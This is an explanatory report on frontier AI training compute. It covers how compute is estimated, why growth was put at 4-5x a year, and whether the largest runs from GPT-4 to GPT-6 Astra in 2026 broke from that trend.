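# Did the growth of frontier AI training compute rise above its earlier trend by 2026?

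## Training compute and the growth rate estimated before 2025

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which has tended to improve performance across many tasks. Before 2025, researchers estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates their training compute.

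A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer's software feeds the model text or other data, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. This first stage, called pretraining, has traditionally been the largest. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task and receives a reward for good ones. Developers have used RL heavily to produce reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

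Training a model consists of multiplying and adding numbers, and each of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip performs in a second. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of the database, lists a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100, an older Nvidia accelerator (a chip built for AI computation). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A single V100 at full speed would need almost 80 years to do this, so developers network thousands of accelerators into a training cluster.

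Quantities that multiply every year are awkward to draw on an ordinary axis. AlexNet, an image classifier from the University of Toronto and a landmark of 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in the same Epoch AI table, and OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 took 2.1 × 10²⁵. If GPT-4 stood one metre high on a chart, GPT-3 would reach a centimetre and a half, and AlexNet about 20 nanometres. A logarithmic axis solves this by giving every multiplication by ten the same height. It also makes steady growth easy to recognise. If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g each year, then after t years

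C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g.

The second expression is linear in t with slope log₁₀ g, so a constant annual growth factor g appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and a change in g changes the slope. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g.

| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
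| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 1,024-fold |
| 4.5x | 5.5 months | 0.65 | 1,845-fold |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125-fold |

The doubling times for the three rates differ by less than a month, but over five years the highest rate gives three times as much compute as the lowest.

### How researchers arrived at four to five times a year

The first estimates differed widely. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI fitted a trend to 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than 11x a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and concluded that growth had stalled, with compute taking over two years to double between 2018 and 2020.

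Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, traced the disagreement to small samples and to the assumption of a single trend. They assembled 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, chosen for citations, historical importance, advances on the state of the art or deployment in a notable setting. They counted the compute used in each system's final training run, excluding earlier trial runs. Across the 98 models from 2010 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. This is growth of 4.4x a year, which later summaries often round to 4x.

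The database behind that paper became Epoch AI's, and by May 2024 it held 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010. That month, Sevilla and Roldán published a new study through Epoch AI. They used the same basic method, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date and calculating intervals by refitting the line to random resamples of the data. They varied which models they included.

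| Models selected | Period (to May 2024) | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models, top 10 by compute at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| The same frontier models, recent years | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models by compute | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
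| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Notable models are the broadest group and include small academic systems that drew many citations, so their trend describes the field more than the largest training runs. To measure frontier growth, Sevilla and Roldán used every model that ranked among the ten largest by compute when it was released. The estimated rate varied only from 5.2x to 5.4x when they set the cut-off anywhere from five to twenty. They found strong evidence that frontier growth had slowed around 2018. One explanation they offered, without much confidence, is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated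 clusters.

The 9.5x for language models looks like an outlier. Language models started out using much less compute than frontier models and caught up around 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, as the technique became popular. Among the largest language models after that, the rate falls to 5.0x a year, although the data are also consistent with a rate as high as 7x. The company estimates use few models and have wide intervals. For OpenAI's flagship GPT series alone, the fit gives 10.9x a year, but it includes only five models and its interval runs from 4x to 63x.

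Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4-5x a year as a summary of these trends and a baseline for future growth. They also checked this range against the largest models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year predicts a largest run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the date of GPT-4, and 5x a year predicts 3 × 10²⁵. They estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, also fell between the two predictions for its date. This check is limited because they estimated the rates partly from the same models. Using only data from before GPT-3, a forecaster in 2020 would have faced a much wider range, from 3.2x a year for notable models to 6.9x for frontier models.

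Epoch AI has since moved to the upper end. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, or about 10,000-fold in total. This uses a narrower definition of "frontier", under which a language model counts if it was among the five largest by compute when it was released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) keeps the top-ten rule for models of all kinds. The *International AI Safety Report* also gives about 5x a year, but its chart of training compute uses Epoch AI's data, so it is hardly an independent estimate.

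The closest match to this 5x in the 2024 study is the rate for the largest language models since mid-2020, which was also 5.0x. The study's 4.2x for recent frontier models covers different models and years, so the difference between 4.2x and 5x does not by itself show an acceleration. Comparing the two closest figures, the central estimate has not changed in two and a half years, though the interval has narrowed. This is a weak test, however, because the newer estimate fits a single line to all the data since 2020, which would average out part of any change since the start of 2025. The 2024 results are a cleaner baseline because they include no model released after May 2024.

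The growth rate among notable models has also stayed close to its earlier value. Epoch AI refitted the trend to 428 models, with data into September 2025, and reports 4.4x a year in its headline and 4.7x in its table of results, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The membership of this group has also changed slightly. In 2024 a paper qualified with more than 1,000 citations. *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's current list of criteria, sets the threshold at more than 5,000 and also admits any model that cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is greater. The cost rule favours models with high compute, so small differences between editions of this series are weak evidence of a change in growth.

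### What would count as a bend

In this report a bend is a lasting change in the annual growth factor. A jump is a single rise in level after which the old factor resumes. Statisticians separate the two with segmented regression, a standard tool for asking whether an event changed a trend. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a methods paper on learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, sets out the usual equation:

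Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε.

Here Y would be the logarithm of training compute, T the time measured from the event, and X a marker that is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, β₃ is the change in slope after it, and ε is noise. Estimating β₃ takes at least two data points on each side of the event, because a line needs two points.

Suppose the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute today and the earlier growth rate is 5x a year. In one scenario, a developer makes a one-time threefold jump during the first year, and growth then continues at 5x a year. In another, the growth rate instead rises to 7x a year and stays there.

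| Years from now | Old rate, 5x | Threefold jump, then 5x | Bend to 7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 49 |
| 3 | 125 | 375 | 343 |
| 4 | 625 | 1,875 | 2,401 |

After one year, the jump has raised compute far more than the bend. After three years, the two levels are within 10% of each other, and the size of the largest run is no longer enough to tell which happened. Annual growth still distinguishes them, because it is back at 5x after the jump but remains 7x after the bend.

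Errors in the compute estimates can look like either one. According to Epoch AI, the best-documented entries in the database have an error range of a factor of three in each direction, and the least certain have a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is among the least certain because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. If the true value after one year were 5 units and the estimate were three times too high, the chart would show 15, the same as in the jump case. Such errors largely cancel in a fit to hundreds of models if they are not all in the same direction, but not in the latest two or three record runs. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting models for a related reason, that outliers tend to dominate them.

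Both kinds of change have happened before. Around 2010, the doubling time of training compute fell from about 21 months to about 6 and stayed there, which is a bend. Sevilla and colleagues found that a group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend implied, while compute for ordinary models kept growing at its earlier rate. That resembles a jump, although they had some doubt about whether the large models formed a separate group.

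The slowdown of 2018 is harder to classify because two unusual systems affect both the kind of break and the baseline growth rate after it. Sevilla and Roldán compared a line that could only change slope with a line that could also jump, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With every frontier model included, the line with a jump scored better. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose compute went mostly into simulated games, the line with only a change of slope scored slightly better. Across the four fits, with and without these systems, the growth rate after the break ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x a year.

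### Two possible causes, four months apart

Two events could in principle have led developers to scale up training compute faster after 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which gave developers a new use for compute, both in RL and in running the finished models. In January 2025, a new US administration took office and began introducing measures in favour of AI.

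The timing of a rise in growth cannot show which of the two events caused it. At 5x a year, the frontier grows by a factor of about 1.7 in four months, well within the threefold error in even a good estimate of a single run. Both causes would also act with a delay, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A rise in 2025 or 2026 would come after both events and be consistent with either explanation. Attributing it to one of them would require other evidence, such as how developers divided their compute between pretraining, RL and serving customers, or which projects went ahead because a federal rule had changed.

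A change in growth could also appear in the size of the largest clusters or in chip sales, each of which has its own earlier rate. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 4x a year would therefore be a large increase for chip sales but at the low end of normal for training compute.

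## How a training run's compute is estimated and what makes it grow

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, researchers estimate it by counting the operations that training required, or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Most of the error in these estimates comes from the inputs, which developers of the largest models often keep secret.

### Counting operations

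For a language model, the usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Text that the model reads twice counts twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, because each layer requires one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error it passes to the layer before it.

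The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act, under which some duties depend on training compute. One worked example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over 70% more. The formula is therefore of little use if a developer publishes a model's size but not the amount of training data.

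The formula also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, which is false for mixture-of-experts models. Their parameters are divided into groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) trained from scratch, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion per token. Epoch AI counts only the active experts for such models. Someone who knew only the total would overestimate the compute 29-fold, which is about the error range of the least certain entries in Epoch AI's database.

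### Counting chips and time

The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30-50% for large training runs. Its example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that trained for about 2,500 V100-days. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the training compute was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

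Not knowing the utilisation is a fairly small problem because the plausible range is narrow, but not knowing the number format can be worse. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI says that missing details about precision and chip settings could change the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, by a factor of four.

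An 8-bit peak can also mislead when the number format is known. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* examines DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train over 55 days. If its chips had an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they ran at about 23% utilisation. Combining this peak with a typical utilisation of 40% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7. With half that peak, as for 16-bit numbers, the same 40% would have given an estimate about 13% too low.

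Epoch AI, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (recommendations from an industry body) all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one when estimating training compute. A developer who switches to 8-bit training can therefore report up to twice as much compute from the same chips in the same time. The switch would raise reported compute once, without a lasting change in its growth rate.

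Both the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI prefer counting operations when the necessary details are available. The hardware formula is more useful for finding out how large a cluster a given run requires. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, or about 7.8 million seconds. With 40% utilisation and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, this takes

5 × 10²⁶ / (7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160,000 chips.

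The assumed speed is roughly that of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, so the answer is about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different clusters for the same run:

| Assumption | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| Three months, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 160,000 |
| 30% utilisation | 210,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 130,000 |
| 8-bit at twice the peak speed | 80,000 |
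| Six months | 80,000 |

A run with this operation count could train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens, or one with half as many active parameters on twice as many tokens.

### When a developer discloses nothing

If the developer publishes neither the data nor the hardware, estimators look for indirect evidence. They can often guess the chip type from the company and the year (Google, for example, would probably have used its own TPUs), and they take the cluster size and training time from press reports or comparable models.

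Epoch AI also infers undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, such as Llama 3. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Epoch AI checks the method by leaving out some of the benchmarks, and combines the result with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

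Estimating compute from benchmark scores works only if the undisclosed model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and, according to Epoch AI, still did significantly worse on benchmarks, because it lacks many of DeepSeek-V3's improvements in architecture. A curve fitted to models like Llama 3 70B would have put DeepSeek-V3 at more than double its real compute. Epoch AI tries to reduce this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but efficiency is hard to judge when a model's design is secret. Benchmark-based estimates are therefore poor evidence that compute growth sped up after 2024, since faster improvement in algorithms or RL methods would make the estimates rise faster even if the true amount of compute did not.

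### The four sources of growth

Because the hardware formula is a product, the annual growth factors of its parts multiply as well:

growth of compute = growth of chip count × growth of chip speed × growth of utilisation × growth of run length.

Epoch AI measured these factors for frontier models released since 2018, again fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity. It used 63 models, each among the ten largest by compute when released, and excluded models fine-tuned from an existing one.

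| Quantity | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Run length | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in compute, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x estimated directly for compute, because many models lack data on one or more factors. When Epoch AI used only models with data on all three, the product was 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate.

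Utilisation is missing from the table because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Among these, it rose about 1.1x a year. It cannot contribute much for long, since going from 40% to 60% would be a one-time gain of 1.5x. Run length has a less obvious limit and has accounted for far more of the growth.

### Longer runs and the nine-month limit

In a separate study of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at the time, Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by about 1.4x a year (90% interval: 1.3x to 1.5x). Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs, but that share is based on models since 2018, whose runs lengthened faster. If compute grows 5x a year, a 1.4x yearly increase in run length accounts for about a fifth of the growth on the same logarithmic scale.

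Epoch AI expects this lengthening to stop at around nine months. The argument goes back to Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They considered a developer with a fixed budget who must finish training by a certain date. Starting later allows the developer to buy better chips for the same money, but leaves less time to use them. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate r, a run of length L that ends on the deadline delivers an amount proportional to

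L × e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Chips alone were improving at r = 0.281 a year, which gives a longest sensible run of about 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten it considerably, because a developer who starts later can also use the newer methods.

Epoch AI's updated calculation assumes that each year chip performance per dollar grows 1.35x and algorithms become 3x as efficient. The combined growth rate is r = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40, which limits a run's length to 1/r, or 0.71 years (8.6 months), with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Rising budgets would be another reason to delay starting a run, but Epoch AI leaves them out because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to the original article in which developers can add chips mid-run while budgets grow and chips and algorithms improve. With the older growth rates,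 the limit in that case is 10.2 months.

If training runs lengthen by 1.4x a year, a 90-day run would grow to nine months in a little over three years. Epoch AI's central estimate for when frontier runs reach the limit is May 2027, but its 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. Runs could therefore have stopped getting longer already, in the same period when one would look for an acceleration in compute growth.

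The compute a run delivers, adjusted for better algorithms, also falls only gradually as the run gets shorter or longer than the best length. With r = 1.40, a six-month run still delivers about 94% of the maximum, and an 18-month run delivers 70%. A developer gains little by extending a run from six months to nine and may prefer to release the model earlier.

There is some evidence that developers do not make the choice in this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 project by students working with Epoch AI researchers, compiled data on 95 training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the shortest of the limits the students tested. But the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, and longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones, although the supposed trade-off implies that they would. The students concluded with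 over 95% confidence that the model did not describe developers' past decisions, although its upper limits remained plausible. In a later comment under the article, Epoch AI largely accepted the point about motives, writing that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but that a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. The limit is therefore better supported than the date on which runs will reach it.

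If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, a trend of 5x a year falls to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x. To stay at 5x, developers would have to make up the difference, for example by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters. The table assumes constant utilisation and chip speed growing 1.41x a year. Its chip-count growth is the remaining factor needed to reach the total.

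| Annual growth | Runs still lengthening | Runs stop lengthening, cluster growth unchanged | Runs stop lengthening, developers keep up 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 1.4x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.41x | 1.41x |
| Number of chips | 2.5x | 2.5x | 3.5x |
| Training compute | 5.0x | 3.6x | 5.0x |

Training compute could thus grow steadily while cluster growth sped up, and it could slow down even if developers kept adding chips as fast as before. Until runs reach the limit on their length, compute can grow faster than clusters because runs are getting longer. A developer who extends a run from three months to six doubles its compute without adding chips, but can do so only once or twice.

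### Counting reinforcement learning

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90-99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Estimates that left out the later stages were therefore only slightly too low. They can be far too low for models trained with heavy use of reinforcement learning, so estimators have to decide which operations count as training.

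Generating attempts during RL is inference, but it counts toward training compute because the model trains on those attempts. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N operations. Training on that token after the attempt is scored takes the usual 6N, so *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8N for each RL token.

Some RL methods also pass the attempts through a frozen copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this extra forward pass, for a total of 10N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gets the same figure by counting an RL token as 5/3 of an ordinary training token.

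Scoring the attempts can add more compute. For maths problems with a known answer, a short program can check the result with negligible compute, but for other tasks the grader may be a large model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring, and recommends that papers report this division along with the total.

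Discarded attempts affect the estimate more than the choice between 8N and 10N does. Under the European Commission's rule for privately generated training data, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Applying this rule to RL with the same selection rate gives 26N per kept token, with 20N for generation, including discarded tokens, and 6N for training. Counting only the kept tokens gives 8N, which misses over two thirds of the compute.

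The Commission's count of training compute leaves out failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum likewise excludes discarded versions of a model. These exclusions keep training compute separate from the full cost of development, which also includes experiments and models that the company never releases, as Denain and Wu explain in an article for Epoch AI.

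The amount of compute that RL adds to a training run varies widely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. Including it raises the total from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the estimate is very uncertain. The share is below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. These additions are all small given that even a good estimate of training compute can be off by a factor of three, but an RL stage as large as pretraining would double the total.

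Epoch AI's database records the compute of a model's pretrained base in the main total, but puts fine-tuning in a column of its own. Depending on how one classifies RL, the same models can then have different growth rates. Suppose a developer's pretraining compute grows 4x in a year while RL catches up from almost nothing:

| Compute (arbitrary units) | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
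| Pretraining | 100 | 400 | 4x |
| RL | 1 | 100 | 100x |
| Total | 101 | 500 | 5x |

Annual growth in that year rises from 4x to 5x in a series that includes RL, but doesn't change in one that leaves it out. If both stages then grow 4x a year, the total also returns to 4x growth, so the developer's compute has increased once without a lasting change in its growth rate. If a developer instead moved chips from pretraining to RL, a pretraining-only series would show a slowdown even if total compute kept growing at its old rate.

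RL also makes the hardware formula less reliable. Generating text one token at a time depends heavily on memory speed, so it usually achieves lower utilisation than ordinary training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes 40% utilisation for ordinary training and less for generation when it prices an RL run. If generation ran at 10% utilisation and the updates at 40%, an RL stage would need 1.75 times as much chip time as pretraining for the same number of operations. An estimator who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% throughout would overstate the RL compute by 75%.

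## The largest training runs from GPT-4 to late 2026

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and was the largest known run when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The largest run since then with a reasonably well-founded estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. That is growth of 4.0x a year, at the low end of the range that researchers had estimated before 2025. There is much less evidence about the training compute of 2026 models.

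| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 31-fold either way | second-hand reports of chips and training time |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | roughly 3-5 × 10²⁶ | at least threefold | size of xAI's cluster and likely training time |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | roughly 2 × 10²⁶ | at least threefold | rule of thumb, ten times GPT-4 |
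| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | at least threefold | Epoch AI's estimate, including RL |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | about 10²⁷ | no range given | one analyst's guess from Anthropic's total compute |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | roughly 0.6-1.3 × 10²⁷ | could be double with 8-bit numbers | calculation below from press reports |

The threefold figures are the minimum for Epoch AI's database and are probably too low for companies that disclose so little.

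The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote when the model was released that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number had meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. The figure excludes the later stages of training. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had switched to using more reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

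Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 includes RL, which was a much larger part of training than it had been for GPT-4. If RL made up half of that total, pretraining took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and pretraining compute grew by only about 3.0x a year between these two record models, compared with 4.0x when RL is counted.

There are no rows for GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 4 or the Grok models of 2026, and a good estimate for any of them could raise the record. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and describes the growth as still exponential. A running maximum stays flat until someone estimates a larger run, so missing estimates for new models look the same as a real slowdown.

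### What press reports imply about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, Axios reported the same number of GPUs and described the cluster as OpenAI's largest so far. Neither article estimates the training compute, but the hardware formula gives a rough figure.

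Suppose the GPUs were Nvidia GB200s, which have a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) comes to

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumption | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 30% utilisation | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
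| 8-bit at twice the peak speed | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| H100 instead of GB200 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

Training time is the least well-supported input because Infobae gives no source for it. The article's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion does not confirm the duration, because it is calculated from the same 90 to 120 days, using 100,000 GPUs at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. The true compute could be higher than these figures if the cluster was much larger than 100,000 GPUs, or if the 90 to 120 days cover only pretraining.

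Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next round of training to use 400,000 GPUs at once, according to Infobae, but he gave no date. With the same chips and training time, that would be four times Astra's compute. If the resulting model came out a year after Astra, training compute would have grown 4x in a year. If it came out after six months, growth would have been twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, though this could be a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

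### Comparing the runs with the earlier trend

One can extend the earlier trend from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at its release by assuming growth of 4x or 5x a year up to the date of each later model. All values below are in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Date | Estimate | Trend at 4x a year | Trend at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3-5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
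| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra (GB200, 40%, 16-bit) | September 2026 | 8-10 | 25 | 54 |

Grok 3 roughly spans the two lines, and Grok 4 is on the lower one. The guess for Mythos is about 30% below the lower line and 64% below the upper one. Astra is further below, at less than half of what growth of 4x a year would predict, and growth from GPT-4 to Astra is about 3x a year. Even the most generous assumptions, with 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and 120 days of training, put Astra at 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or growth of 4.1x a year.

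The estimates suggest that the largest runs kept growing at about their old rate until mid-2025 and may have slowed since. The slowdown is doubtful because it depends on one guess and one calculation from press reports, and because a larger model may be missing from the list. The evidence for an acceleration is even weaker, though so few estimates with such large errors could easily fail to show a moderate change in the growth rate.

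GPT-4 may also be a poor starting point. Epoch AI fitted its 5x trend to the top five language models, and a model that sets a compute record will usually lie above that trend line. If GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, a trend that starts from it will be too high at every later date and could hide an acceleration.

One way to allow for this is to assume the fitted line passed through half of GPT-4's compute in March 2023. Another is to start from GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, which avoids relying on the very uncertain estimate for GPT-4. The ranges below, again in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, assume growth of 4x to 5x a year.

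| Starting point | July 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.0-8.4 | 14-28 | 25-54 |
| Half of GPT-4 | 2.5-4.2 | 7-14 | 12-27 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7-12 | 10-39 | 18-75 |
| Estimated run | 5 (Grok 4) | 10 (Mythos) | 8-10 (Astra) |

With the lower starting point, Grok 4 is above both lines, by a factor of 2.0 at 4x growth and 1.2 at 5x. Mythos is between them, and Astra is still below both unless OpenAI trained it with 8-bit numbers. If the lines start from GPT-3, Grok 4 is inside the range and Mythos is at its lower edge.

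The result for Grok 4 is weak evidence of faster growth. Like GPT-4, Grok 4 held the record for training compute, so it should be above a line fitted to the top five. If both models were at twice the height of the line, compute would have grown between them at exactly the line's rate. Grok 4's excess over the line is also smaller than the threefold error in a good estimate.

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew about 4.2x a year, less than the 5x that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020. Both figures can be correct because GPT-3 was many times larger than most other language models of its day, and several developers have since trained models close to the record. The typical frontier model has therefore grown faster than the record. A forecaster who applied the 5x rate to the record would overestimate it for 2025 and might wrongly conclude that growth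 had slowed.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Mythos gained about as much on this index in two months as earlier models had gained in six. Commentators disagreed about how much of the gain came from extra training compute.

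Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Anthropic had trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. He based this on the company's overall supply of compute, and he expected that larger or better pretraining explained much of the model's improvement. Another commentator compared his estimate with Epoch AI's long-run trend and found that it roughly matched what the trend implied for a new record training run.

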